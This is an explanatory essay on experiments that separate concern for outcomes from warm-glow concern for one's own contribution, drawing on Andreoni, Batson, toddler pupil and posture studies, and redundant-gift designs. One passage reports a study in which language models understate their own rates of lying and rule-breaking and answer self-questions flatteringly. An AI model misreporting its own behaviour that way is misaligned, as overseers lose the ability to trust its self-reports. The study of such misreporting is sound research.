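# Behavioral tests separating concern for outcomes from concern for one's own contribution

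## Two motives that lead to the same helpful act

People and AI systems may help others for several reasons, two of which are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Outcome concern* is wanting a good result to occur, whoever or whatever brings it about. *Contribution concern* is wanting to play a part in achieving the result, beyond the value of the result itself. Economists have studied the difference since the 1980s, mostly through charitable giving, and researchers in other fields, including AI, have since taken it up.

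Suppose a volunteer arrives at a food bank and learns that another crew stocked the shelves the night before. If she only wanted families to have food, relief would be the natural response, since the food is there and she has a free morning. Disappointment would suggest that she also wanted to help provide it herself. If the other crew hadn't come, she would have stocked the shelves in either case, and an observer couldn't have told whether she had this second motive.

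Her feelings are only a clue to her motive, since she may be disappointed about the bus fare, or relieved because she never wanted to come. Whether she then goes home or looks for something to carry is better evidence. Researchers who study these motives mostly use choices of that kind, in situations they design so that the two motives lead to different actions.

### Andreoni's model

The usual way to formalize the difference comes from the economist James Andreoni. Earlier models treated charity as a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it no matter who pays, and assumed that donors care only about the total given. As Andreoni recounts in *Charitable Giving* (2007), these models predict that a vanishingly small fraction of people in a large population will donate, because almost everyone does better by leaving the giving to others. Yet almost 70% of American households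 report giving to charity.

Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, therefore let the donor's own gift count separately. The donor's satisfaction, or utility, is

u(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total benefit to others, which economists measure as the sum of everyone's gifts, and g is her own gift. She divides her income between x and g. Her gift enters the formula twice, once inside G and once by itself, and Andreoni called the satisfaction that comes from g by itself a *warm glow*.

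The formula covers three kinds of giver. Without g, it becomes u(x, G) and describes a *pure altruist*, who values a dollar donated by a stranger as much as a dollar she donates herself, except that the stranger's dollar costs her nothing. Without G, it becomes u(x, g) and describes a *pure warm-glow giver*, who gives for the experience of giving and doesn't care what the charity receives. A giver with both terms is an *impure altruist*.

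All three types exist among real donors. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, asked 85 students to divide money between themselves and books for a child whose home had burned, and estimated the strength of each term for each student. They classed 43.5% as pure altruists, 38.8% as impure altruists and 9% as warm-glow givers only. They could not estimate the remaining seven, nearly all of whom gave everything or nothing each time. The percentages depend on the mathematical form they chose for u and on a cause that students plainly found moving, so they don't show how common each type is among donors in general.

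### Why a gift does not reveal its motive

When a donor adds a dollar to her gift and nobody else changes theirs, her own contribution (g) and total contributions (G) both rise by a dollar. She keeps giving until the last dollar is worth as much to her given away as kept. The value of giving that dollar away is the value she places on a slightly larger G plus the value she places on a slightly larger g. An observer who sees only the size of her gift can infer the sum of these two values, but not how much each contributes.

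For example, Ana and Ben have $40 each. Ana is a pure altruist with utility ½ ln x + ½ ln G, and Ben is a pure warm-glow giver with utility ½ ln x + ½ ln g, where x is the money each person keeps, G is the total given to their cause, and g is their own gift. (The logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for a little less than the one before.) As long as each is the only donor to their cause, G equals g, so Ana and Ben have the same utility function and each gives $20. If their incomes rise to $60, each gives $30, and they also respond identically to a tax deduction. An observer could watch them make these choices for years without learning which of them is the altruist.

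Now a stranger gives the charity $10. Ana cuts her gift to $15, which leaves $25 for her and $25 for the charity, the even split she prefers. Ben still gives $20. Suppose instead that a sponsor promises to bring the charity's total to exactly $20 by covering whatever the donor does not, so that each dollar from the donor replaces a dollar from the sponsor. Ana then keeps all her money, while Ben still gives $20. An impure altruist who put a quarter of the weight on G and a quarter on g would also have started at $20, but would give about $18 after the stranger's gift and about $13 under the sponsor's promise.

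The sponsor's promise makes the donor's gift *redundant help*, meaning help without which the result would be the same. The example also shows how tests can separate the two motives. A researcher can hold the result fixed and vary the agent's part in it, so that any response comes from g, or hold the agent's part fixed and vary the result, so that any response comes from G. Some designs set the motives against each other, for instance by offering to replace the agent with someone who would do the job better, so that she improves the result by giving up her part.

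Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, held the result fixed, with a promise much like the sponsor's. Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007), in *Altruism in Experiments*, describe two studies that took the opposite approach, using a game in which players put tokens into a common pot. Each token pays something back to the player who gave it and something to everyone else, and the researchers varied the two payments separately. If a token costs the player the same but does more for the others, only a player who cares about the others has a reason to give more. Palfrey and Prisbrey found that warm glow dominated, while Goeree, Holt and Laury found mostly altruism. Crumpler and Grossman suggest a reason for the difference. The price of giving a token varied over a wide range in Palfrey and Prisbrey's game and took only two values in the other, while the benefit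 to others varied about equally in both. Each team may therefore have found more of the motive that its design was better at bringing out.

Researchers can also measure the volunteer's feelings. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, call a brain-imaging experiment by Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart perhaps the most convincing evidence of warm glow. Some transfers from each participant's $100 fee to a charity were compulsory, like a tax, and others happened only if the participant agreed. The charity received the same amount either way, but brain activity indicated more pleasure when the participant had chosen the transfer. Participants also preferred larger donations to smaller ones when they had no choice, as they would if they cared about the outcome. People may simply like being asked, which would also explain the extra pleasure.

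In tests of this kind, a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Crumpler and Grossman note that a test with a fixed outcome can confirm warm glow but cannot rule it out, because a person may feel some glow and still think it not worth the money. The two motives may also be linked. Andreoni and colleagues think it most likely that the more strongly someone wants to act unselfishly, the more satisfaction she gets from doing so. For such a person, making the gift pointless may remove the warm glow that the test is meant to detect.

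### Credit, difference-making and duty

The g in the formula covers more than contribution concern. Andreoni and Payne describe warm glow as something of a black box that could include sympathy, guilt, following a norm and others' approval, and they say its slightly mocking name is meant to remind readers of this. Three of the possible motives are easy to mistake for contribution concern.

*Credit* is recognition, from others or from oneself, for having brought about a result. A volunteer who wants credit from others would be content if the food bank mistakenly thanked her for shelves that somebody else had stocked. A volunteer with contribution concern would not, and she would be glad to have done the work even if no one ever heard about it. Anonymity separates the two motives fairly well when the credit would come from other people. But someone who gives in secret can still give herself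 credit, and it is hard to see what experiment would cleanly separate wanting that credit from wanting to have taken part.

Wanting to make a difference is closer still. A *difference-making preference* concerns how much better one's own act makes things, not how good things are. It depends on *counterfactual impact*, the gap between what happens if the agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. When gifts simply add up, that gap equals g, and the formula is the same for a donor who wants to make a difference and one who wants to take part. The two motives predict different choices when the gift displaces someone else's. Ben's $20 under the sponsor's promise gets the charity nothing extra, so a donor who wanted to make a difference would keep the money, as Ana does, though for a different reason. Crumpler and Grossman point out that their design rules out this motive for giving, which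 the economist Duncan had named impact philanthropy. At the food bank, a volunteer who wants to make a difference sees no use in joining a crew that would finish on time without her, while one with contribution concern might join happily.

A volunteer may also come out of duty, because she promised to or because she believes that people in her position ought to. Duty, like contribution concern, is about her own act, so it belongs in g in the formula. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a person who feels guilty unless she donates a certain percentage of her income. They count her as a pure warm-glow giver because what the child receives makes no difference to her gift, though she may feel no glow at all. One way to detect duty is to release the person from the obligation. If the coordinator says the shelves are full and she can go, a volunteer who came only because it was her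 shift leaves with a clear conscience, but so does one who only wanted the families fed. Relief therefore does not establish outcome concern. Some duties also allow no release. A person who believes she must give a tenth of her income will keep giving it whatever others do, and will behave just like Ben.

### Why asking is not enough

Asking volunteers about their motives may not separate the two kinds, because both can truthfully say they want the families fed, and few people have had occasion to find out how they would feel if someone else did the feeding. Andreoni and colleagues add that people may need to see themselves as altruists before they act altruistically, and can keep that self-image only by being generous. If so, a person asked about her motives has a self-image to protect, which makes her answer less trustworthy. Andreoni and Payne observe that motives other than interest in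 the charity's work are difficult to detect in surveys and tax returns, and they credit experiments with some of the field's greatest insights. Even in experiments, Andreoni and colleagues say, researchers identify altruism only by elimination, as the behavior left after they have ruled out every selfish motive they can specify.

Language models answer questions about themselves fluently. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers describe the particular model that gives them. They used nine evaluations of behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task, and measured how often each model showed the behavior under various conditions. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones, from six laboratories in total. They ran the leading models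 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which brought the sample to twelve entries.

Models' predictions of their own behavior had almost no correlation with what they did (+0.04) when they saw only a description of the situation. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, answered 0% for every subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked them what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions, the answers predicted each model's behavior about as well (+0.28). The average of what the other models said about themselves predicted it better (+0.35). Larger models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge.

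The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" was that, on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

None of the nine evaluations dealt with sharing or giving up a task, so applying the result to contribution concern goes slightly beyond the data. If someone asks an AI agent whether it minds another system finishing its work, the flattering answer is obvious, and text about AI assistants contains many examples of it. We would therefore expect an agent to say it cares only about the task getting done, whether or not that is true. The study also gives a reason to prefer records of behavior to testimony. A model given its own measured history made predictions that reached a correlation of +0.19, while a separate model given the same history reached +0.28.

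### Mission-driven organizations

Employers face a practical version of this problem, which drew a second group of economists to the subject. Ghatak (2026) describes organizations in which output is hard to measure and people work partly for warm glow, for the mission or for a sense of identity. A school that cannot measure a teacher's contribution cannot easily tie pay to it, so it has to rely on the teacher's own motivation. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, showed that matching workers to a mission they share reduces the need to tie pay closely to results, but can also entrench resistance to innovation.

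Concern for one's own contribution could be one reason people resist changes that leave them with less to do. Suppose two teachers spoke equally warmly about reading in their job interviews, but one wants children to read and the other wants to be the one who teaches them. The first should welcome a program that teaches children to read sooner, even if it leaves her with less to do, while the second may oppose it.

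## When someone else provides the help

In some experiments, psychologists introduce a participant to a person in need and lead the participant to expect a chance to help, but another person, or luck, meets the need first. They then measure how the participant feels. A participant who cares only about the outcome should be as pleased as if they had helped, while one who cares about their own contribution should be less pleased, because they have lost their part in the result.

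The comparison also needs a group who see the need go unmet. Without that group, a participant who didn't care at all would look just like one who cared only about the outcome, because both would feel the same whoever helped. The participant has nothing to choose when someone else helps, so researchers have to measure feelings, and they have done this using reported mood, pupil size, posture and brain activity. If a researcher tells an AI system that another system will do the work, none of these measures is available, and the evidence has to come from what the first system does next.

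### Batson's mood experiment

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help purely for another person's sake. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathy for someone in need, by which he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, makes people want that person to be better off as an end in itself. His opponents argued that people help for selfish reasons, because they have learned that helping someone they feel for brings praise from others and pride in themselves, and they want these rewards.

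In 1988 Batson and colleagues published an experiment that removed the chance to earn such rewards. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes the procedure. Participants learned that another person was about to receive electric shocks and that they would be able to help the person avoid them, without risk or sacrifice. Half of the participants later learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Within each half, some heard that the person still faced the shocks, and others heard that, also by chance, the threat had gone. The researchers then recorded how each participant's reported mood had changed.

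Only the person who helps earns praise or feels proud of helping. A participant who wanted that praise or pride should be disappointed to lose an easy chance to help, and equally disappointed whether the shocks are canceled or go ahead, because neither gives her anything to be proud of. A participant who wanted the other person to be safe should feel better if the shocks are canceled than if they go ahead, and as good as if she had prevented them herself.

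Participants who reported high empathy reacted as if they wanted the other person to be safe. Their moods improved more in the three situations in which the person escaped the shocks than in the one in which the shocks were still to come, and learning that luck had already removed the threat did not lower their mood. Participants with low empathy showed no reliable pattern. The evidence that high-empathy participants cared about the outcome is stronger than the evidence that they did not mind losing the chance to help. The latter is a null result, and a mood questionnaire could have missed a faint warm glow from helping.

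In this experiment Batson relied on participants' reports of their empathy. In many others he and his colleagues induced it, usually by asking some participants to imagine how the person in need felt and others to stay objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) found that asking people to imagine the other person's feelings may do little to raise empathy, while asking them to stay objective lowers it. If so, participants in the "high-empathy" groups were closer to their ordinary state than Batson supposed.

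Batson was testing for selfishness, but concern for one's own contribution need not be selfish. In *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joshua May (2011) gives the example of Nate, a driver who sees a car flip over and runs to free the woman trapped under it. Other people could free her, but Nate wants to be the one who helps her, and not as a means to anything else. May classes this desire as altruistic because nothing can satisfy it unless the woman benefits. Yet Nate would not get what he wanted if a bystander reached her first, even though he never wanted praise. A participant like Nate should have minded losing the chance to prevent the shocks, so Batson's result is evidence against his kind of motive as much as against a wish for praise.

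### Wanting to see the person better off

Shortly after the mood experiment, Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed another selfish motive that it could not detect. They suggested that people who feel empathy help to share the other person's joy at being out of trouble. This *empathic joy* doesn't depend on who ends the trouble, so Batson's participants could have felt it just as strongly when luck ended the trouble. Unlike outcome concern, it requires the helper to find out how things went. Someone who simply wanted the person to be well would want that even if she would never learn the result.

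Batson and colleagues (1991), in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*, ran three experiments to test whether empathy leads people to help so that they can share the other person's joy. In one, participants could help a young woman, but only some expected to hear afterwards whether her situation had improved. If they helped in order to share her joy, empathy should have made them more helpful only when they expected news.

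In the other two experiments, participants could not help. They learned about a person in need and then chose between hearing a second interview with that person and one with someone else. Before choosing, they learned that the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of substantial improvement by the second interview. If participants wanted to share the person's joy, they should have chosen the second interview more often as the chance of improvement rose.

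None of the experiments produced that result. Batson and Shaw report that in the interview experiments, participants with high empathy chose to hear from the person again more often than participants with low empathy did, and better odds of good news did not make them more likely to do so. Only participants with low empathy showed any hint of that trend. People who choose to hear what is probably bad news are not just seeking a pleasant moment, though they may want to end their own worry.

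### Objections to Batson's program

Worry is also a problem for the mood experiment, because anyone upset by the thought of another person's electric shocks will feel better once the threat is gone, whoever removed it. Batson drew his answer from a different set of experiments, in which participants could end their own discomfort by leaving.

In one of these, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* covers in detail, students watched what they took to be live video of a student named Elaine receiving shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some had to keep watching, while others could leave. Students with low empathy tended to help only if they would otherwise have to keep watching, while those with high empathy tended to help in either case. Stocks and colleagues later tested critics' objection that people who feel for Elaine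 would expect to keep thinking about her after they left. They found that empathy went with helping even when participants believed they could easily put the victim out of their minds. But when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, even participants with considerable empathy were more likely to leave if they could.

The most serious criticism is of this habit of ruling out one selfish explanation at a time. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) point out that ruling out guilt in one situation and sadness in another does not rule out selfishness, since a different selfish motive may have been at work in each. They therefore measured several motives together. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, imagined that this person had just been evicted,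 and chose how much help to offer, if any. The students also rated their sadness, distress and empathy, and their sense of "oneness" with the person, partly by choosing among pairs of overlapping circles. Empathy predicted willingness to help, but not once the researchers accounted for oneness. They found the same in two further studies and concluded that people help those close to them partly because they see themselves in those people.

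Batson and colleagues answered with two experiments that avoided what they considered flaws in these studies, and empathy again predicted helping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also doubtful that choosing overlapping circles or being willing to say "we" shows that people have stopped distinguishing themselves from others. A larger study by McAuliffe and colleagues, with 680 participants, confirmed the link between empathy and helping but did not confirm what motivated the help.

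Oneness makes little difference to whether people care who does the helping. A participant who feels the victim's troubles as her own should be glad to see the shocks canceled, whoever cancels them. The objection to testing one motive at a time matters more, because Batson's mood experiment covers a narrow case. Helping required no sacrifice, and participants lost the opportunity to help by chance. Losing it to another person might hurt more, since that person would then have what they wanted.

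### Toddlers and a dropped crayon

In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello (2012) tried this with another person as the helper, and with participants who were probably too young to care much about their reputations. They tested 36 two-year-olds in three groups of twelve. Each child looked through what seemed to be the window of a small house but was actually a screen. A man inside was drawing a picture or stacking cans. He dropped his crayon or his last can and reached for it, looking mildly upset.

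A parent then carried the child into the house, where the man himself was reaching for the object. Children in one group were free to hand it to him, and ten of the twelve did so both times. Parents held the other children back. For some of the children held back, a second adult picked the object up after a few seconds, about when the free children had. For the rest, nobody did, and the man gave up.

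When the child was back at the window, an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when the sympathetic nervous system is aroused. Since just before the visit, pupils had widened by an average of 11% in children who saw nobody help, but by only 4% in both the children who helped and those who watched the second adult help. Hepach and colleagues concluded that toddlers want the person to get help and don't need to provide it themselves. They argue that if the children had wanted credit, those who saw someone else help should have stayed aroused.

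Frustration at being held back can't explain the result, because parents held back the children in both groups that only watched. But each group had only twelve children, so the study could have missed a modest difference between helping and watching.

Hepach and colleagues also considered whether toddlers simply like to see an interrupted action completed. They think not, because other research had found that toddlers are more likely to help people they feel sympathy for. If toddlers only wanted to see the action completed, it shouldn't matter whom they were helping.

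### What a wide pupil means

In *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) objected that pupil size shows how aroused a child is but not why. Attention, surprise and mental effort all widen the pupils. A child who has seen the man go without his crayon may just be keeping an unfinished event in mind.

The explanation they find most compelling is that toddlers enjoy joining in with adults. When a man drops a crayon, the child is excited by the chance to take part. Her arousal falls if she hands it back, because she has taken part, and also if another adult does, because the chance has passed. This explanation doesn't require her to care about the man at all.

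Pletti and colleagues support this with two later experiments by Hepach's group. In one, twelve objects lay on the floor, and the adult needed only half of them. Children with wider pupils were quicker to pick something up, but were no more likely to start with an object the adult needed. In the other, two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on an adult's playground and reached for a towel to give to the adult. Sometimes another adult took the towel first and handed it over. The children's pupils then stayed wider than when they handed it over themselves. Pletti and colleagues argue that children who cared only about the adult would have calmed down whoever handed over the towel. Hepach's group attributed the difference to guilt.

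The towel experiment indicates that toddlers' pupils can reflect who gave the help, so the equal figures in 2012 are less likely to mean only that the measure was too crude. Hepach's group later observed the same heightened arousal when the adult in need had earlier helped the child. Together, these results narrow the original finding, since two-year-olds may be indifferent to who helps only when they have nothing to put right and no favor to return.

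Pletti and colleagues suggested adding two conditions, one in which children can interact with the adult without helping and one in which the adult makes no requests. Hepach and several colleagues instead used a measure that shows whether a feeling is pleasant.

### Five-year-olds

People hold themselves more upright when they are pleased. Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping in early childhood*, used a depth-sensing camera to record the chest height of 31 two-year-olds and 33 five-year-olds as they walked across a room. An adult with one arm in a sling dropped something needed for a game. On half of the trials the child could pick it up, and on the others a second adult got there just before the child. The researchers compared the child's posture on the walk back with their posture on earlier walks, when nothing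 had happened.

After two-year-olds helped, their chests were 0.30 cm lower than on the earlier walks, and after the other adult helped, they were 0.31 cm lower. Five-year-olds' chests were at the same height as before when they had helped, but 0.56 cm lower when someone else had. The children's hip height showed no such pattern, so the older children were not just walking with more bounce after helping.

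The two-year-olds' result is some evidence against the idea that toddlers mainly want to join in, since losing their turn didn't seem to disappoint them, but it is not decisive. Somebody always helped in this experiment, so equal postures could also mean that the toddlers didn't much care. Hepach and colleagues argue that they did care, relying on an earlier study in which toddlers stood less upright after doing something that benefited nobody.

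The five-year-olds did seem to want to do the helping themselves, and Hepach and colleagues think they wanted the credit. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 59 five-year-olds. A child was filling in a picture when a vase fell from a table, apparently by accident, while its owner was out of the room. Children who put the vase back in front of two other adults stood 0.34 cm taller than on their earlier walks, and those who did it alone stood 0.49 cm lower. But the audience had a similar effect on children who had merely finished their own picture (0.64 cm taller, against 0.53 cm lower). Hepach and colleagues acknowledge that five-year-olds may enjoy completing any task while people are watching.

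They also considered whether older children just prefer to do things themselves, but doubted it, partly because that preference appears by about 20 months. Also, five-year-olds who replaced the vase unobserved stood about as low as those in the first experiment who had watched another adult help. If taking part were satisfying in itself, the children who replaced the vase should have stood taller. This is the best evidence in the paper that five-year-olds want credit and not just a part in the result, but it compares different children doing different tasks. A cleaner test would vary who helps while nobody is watching the child.

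Hepach still takes a developmental view. In *How developing prosocial motivations shape children's altruism*, Hepach and Daniel (2026) distinguish intrinsic, extrinsic and strategic motives for helping, and argue that the order in which children acquire them matters to anyone trying to improve young people's lives. Other observations also fit the idea that concern for credit comes late. For example, toddlers help about as often when nobody is watching. Philosophers have been more cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on young children has done much less than Batson's to exclude selfish explanations, and even toddlers may help because adults have rewarded them for it before.

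### Compulsory and voluntary giving

Brain imaging suggests that adults can have both motives at once. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) studied compulsory and chosen transfers to a charity. Even the compulsory transfers produced activity in brain areas associated with reward, as one would expect if participants were glad that the charity had the money. Participants who responded more strongly to the charity's gains also gave more when they had the choice.

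The extra brain activity after voluntary transfers looks like warm glow, but a compulsory transfer differs from help given by someone else. When the money comes out of the participant's own fee, she still makes the sacrifice but doesn't choose it. Inferring pleasure from brain activity also has some of the weakness of inferring concern from pupil size, because the brain areas that respond to rewards also respond to other things.

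### Relief at being spared the effort

Helping usually takes some effort, and somebody who hears that the job is done may be relieved to have escaped it. Suppose that the good result is worth V to her, that taking part is worth w, and that the effort costs her c. Her satisfaction is then

- V + w − c if she helps,
- V if someone else helps,
- 0 if nobody does.

The gap between the last two is V, so the design can detect outcome concern fairly directly. The gap between the first two is w − c, which mixes contribution concern with effort. If V is 10 and w and c are both 3, she ends up with 10 whoever helps, and a researcher will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about taking part. The same problem can hide contribution concern in toddlers. Picking up a crayon is easy, but walking up to an unfamiliar man may not be, and two of the twelve children who were free to help him never did. When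 people are happier to have helped, as the five-year-olds were, effort can't be the explanation, because it would make them less happy.

Batson reduced the problem by letting participants help without giving anything up. Some participants in his experiment did the helping task after learning that chance had already removed the threat of shocks, so they did the same work as those whose efforts spared the other person. Among participants with high empathy, mood improved in both groups. Either they got little extra satisfaction from preventing the shocks themselves, or they could get it from doing the task even when it wasn't needed.

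## When the help changes nothing

Some of Batson's participants did a helping task that chance had already made unnecessary, but they gave up nothing to do it, so we learn little from their choice. Economists have studied this kind of help by letting people pay for a gift that, like Ana's and Ben's under the sponsor's promise, cannot change the result.

### A charity that always gets $10

Crumpler and Grossman ran their experiment with students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota. Each student chose a charity from a list of ten and learned that the experimenter would send it $10. The student also received $10 and could give any part of it to the same charity, but for every dollar she gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less. If she gave $2, she kept $8 and the charity still got $10, with $2 from her and $8 from the experimenter. In the last of the six sessions, both amounts were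 $15.

In Andreoni's formula, a student who passes g dollars has utility

u(10 − g, 10, g)

because she keeps 10 − g and the charity has $10 whatever she does. A pure altruist doesn't care about the last term, which leaves u(10 − g, 10). Each dollar she passes makes the first number smaller and does nothing to the second, so she passes nothing, however much she values the charity's work. A student who feels a warm glow passes her first dollar if the glow from it is worth more to her than the dollar.

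Misunderstanding is a serious problem for this design because a student who misunderstands the role of the experimenter's money can err only by giving, which makes her look like a warm-glow giver. After the experiment, Crumpler and Grossman asked students how much a charity would have received in total if they had passed $5. Only 72% clearly understood. Among the 102 who did, 56.9% had given something. The average gift in this group, counting those who gave nothing, was 20.8% of their money.

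From the third session on, just before they decided, students also took a short quiz about a fictional Sarah who passes $4 to her charity. In the two sessions without the quiz, 77% of students gave, compared with 51% in the four sessions with it. The quiz may have cleared up some remaining confusion, or students may have taken it as a hint that giving was pointless. Donors in the first two sessions could also choose to have their names listed in the letter to the charity, which would have attracted students who wanted credit. The average gift hardly differed, at 19% without the quiz and 21% with it.

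Crumpler and Grossman compare their 20% with other experiments, in which gifts did add to the charity's total and students gave between 30% and 50% of their money. They infer that warm glow motivates a substantial part of all giving. They may be right, but dividing one percentage by the other doesn't give warm glow's share, because the amounts each motive would produce alone don't sum to the total gift. The impure altruist in the earlier example, who had $40 and put equal weight on the charity's total and her own gift, gave $20 as the only donor and about $13 under the sponsor's promise. Dividing 13 by 20 would suggest that two-thirds of her giving came from warm glow. But she would also have given about $13 with the same concern for the charity and no warm glow, so either motive alone would produce most of the gift.

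### Kindness to the experimenter

A gift in this experiment does change one thing, which is how much the experimenter pays. A student who passes $4 saves the experimenter $4, and Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge that some students may have given for that reason. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, tested how much this matters. Their participants, at the University of Southampton, made three separate decisions about how to divide £10, in random order:

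- between themselves and the experimenters,
- between themselves and a charity that would get exactly £10 in any case, as in Crumpler and Grossman's design,
- between themselves and a charity that would get only what they gave.

Tonin and Vlassopoulos analyzed the choices of 196 people who had understood the rules well enough. On average, they gave £1.74 to the experimenters and £1.82 to the charity whose total could not change. About the same share gave something in each case (45% and 43%). One participant explained a redundant gift by writing, "I wanted to help the uni save some money." In the published version (2014), Tonin and Vlassopoulos conclude that Crumpler and Grossman's design is not a clean test of warm glow.

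But equal averages don't show that the same people gave both times for the same reason. Of the 84 participants who made a redundant gift to charity, 24 gave the experimenters nothing when they had the chance, so kindness to the experimenters is an unlikely motive for their redundant gifts. These 24 gave £3.38 on average when the gift was redundant and £3.33 when it was the charity's only income, as people would if they felt a warm glow from giving and didn't care about the outcome.

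Tonin and Vlassopoulos used this group to estimate how much giving came from warm glow. Their upper estimate, 28% of the £10 in participants' first decision, attributes all redundant giving to warm glow. For their lower estimate, 22%, they assumed that the people who also gave to the experimenters felt at least as much warm glow as the 24 who did not. When the gift did add to the charity's income, participants gave an average of 48% in their first decision, and Tonin and Vlassopoulos attribute the remaining 20 to 26 percentage points to pure altruism. This subtraction treats the motives as additive, so it probably understates concern for outcomes.

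Another experiment avoids the problem of the experimenter's savings, because gifts to the charity saved the experimenter nothing. As Crumpler and Grossman describe it, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston started some students with $18 for themselves and $2 for a charity, and others with $15 and $5, and then let them give more. Some students learned only the starting amounts. Others were told that they had begun with $20 and that a tax had moved part of it to the charity. The larger transfer reduced students' own giving dollar for dollar when they knew about the tax, but not when they knew only the starting amounts. A pure altruist would respond only to the amounts, which were the same under both descriptions. The students seem to have counted the tax as their own contribution if they knew it had come from them.

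### Earlier gifts and later ones

Tonin and Vlassopoulos also found a way to detect warm glow without a redundant gift. Participants made three decisions, knowing that a random draw would pick the only one that counted. The draw affects how much money a participant keeps and how much good the charity does, but it may not affect warm glow, because someone who has just decided to give £5 can feel generous before she knows whether the gift will be made.

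Suppose that she feels warm glow W for the gift she is deciding on now, g, and for a fraction λ of what she gave in earlier decisions, h. In the third decision her utility is then

W(g + λh) + ⅓ [c(10 − g) + A(G)]

where c is the value of the money she keeps and A the value of the charity's total. The ⅓ is the chance that this decision counts. If each extra pound of giving adds less glow than the one before, a larger h leaves less to gain from g, and she gives less. A pure altruist has no W, so her earlier gifts are irrelevant and she should give the same amount whether a decision comes first or last.

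Average gifts fell in all three situations:

| Recipient | When first | When second | When third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters | £2.57 | £1.38 | £1.22 |
| A charity that gets £10 regardless | £2.80 | £1.62 | £1.14 |
| A charity that gets only the gift | £4.79 | £4.17 | £3.80 |

Between the first position and the last, redundant gifts fell by 59%, while gifts that increased the charity's income fell by only 21%. Tonin and Vlassopoulos considered whether participants had lost interest in the experimenters once they realized that charities were also an option. That could explain the first row of the table but not the other two, where the comparison should have made the charity look more deserving.

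The decline is good evidence of a motive tied to the participant's own act, but it does not show that the motive is pleasure. Someone who feels she ought to give something could stop once she has done so. Participants may also have grown more comfortable with keeping the money. Contributions usually fall too in experiments where groups give to a common pot over many rounds, and economists have attributed this to strategy and learning. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that fading warm glow may also be part of the cause.

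If warm glow comes with the decision, a random draw also lowers its expected cost, since the participant gets all of the glow but has only a one-in-three chance of paying for it. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest this is one reason redundant gifts in the first decision were larger in Southampton (28% of the money) than in Minnesota (about 20%), where most students made a single decision that counted.

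After participants had made the three decisions, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them £10 to cancel whichever one the draw had picked. In the published version, Tonin and Vlassopoulos report that almost a quarter of participants accepted, and about a third opted out of a positive donation. They read this as a sign that people had given to protect their self-image. Someone who mainly wanted the charity to have the money would have had no obvious reason to take it back a few minutes later.

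### Two gifts from the same person

Researchers can classify individuals by letting each person make a redundant gift and then an effective one. Gangadharan and colleagues introduced this two-gift task in 2018, and Chan, Knowles and colleagues used it with 357 people online in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives* (2024). Each participant had 100 points, worth a penny each, and first chose how many to give to a charity that would receive 100 points regardless of their choice. They then learned, to their surprise, that they could also give some of their remaining points, which would be added to the charity's 100.

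| Redundant gift | Effective gift | Classification | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Non-donor | 6% |
| Yes | No | Warm-glow giver | 36% |
| No | Yes | Pure altruist | 9% |
| Yes | Yes | Impure altruist | 48% |

The labels are less reliable than they look, because participants who gave all 100 points the first time had nothing left and never received the second offer. These 83 people make up almost two-thirds of the warm-glow category. They may have cared a great deal about the charity's total, but the task gave them no way to show it.

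The task also fails to detect moderate concern for outcomes, because the charity is guaranteed 100 points. Ana, the pure altruist from the first example, likes an even split between herself and the charity. She would start with 100 points, see that the charity also had 100, give nothing either time, and so count as a "non-donor." The impure altruist with equal weights on G and g would give 33 points, then stop, and so count as a warm-glow giver.

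The classification also assumes that warm glow runs out after the first gift, since otherwise it could explain the second gift too. Gangadharan and colleagues checked this with 18 people who did the redundant task twice. These participants gave the first time, but none gave the second time. This supports the assumption, but the sample is small, and some participants may have stopped giving because they had worked out by then that their gifts did nothing.

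Chan and colleagues wanted to know how strong each motive was, particularly among the impure altruists, who vary a lot in how they give. They assumed that everyone has a utility function of the kind used for Ana and Ben,

(1 − β − γ) ln x + β ln g + γ ln G

where β is the weight on the person's own gift and γ the weight on the charity's total. Two gifts are enough to work out both weights.

Suppose a participant gives 20 points in each choice. In the first, G can't change, so she divides her points in proportion to the weights on x and g. She keeps 80 and gives 20, so x has four times the weight of g. In the second, Chan and colleagues hold her warm glow at the level of her first gift, so she trades off only x and G. She ends with 60 points and the charity with 120, so G has twice the weight of x. The weights on x, g and G are therefore in the ratio 4 : 1 : 8 and must sum to 1, so β is 1/13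 and γ is 8/13.

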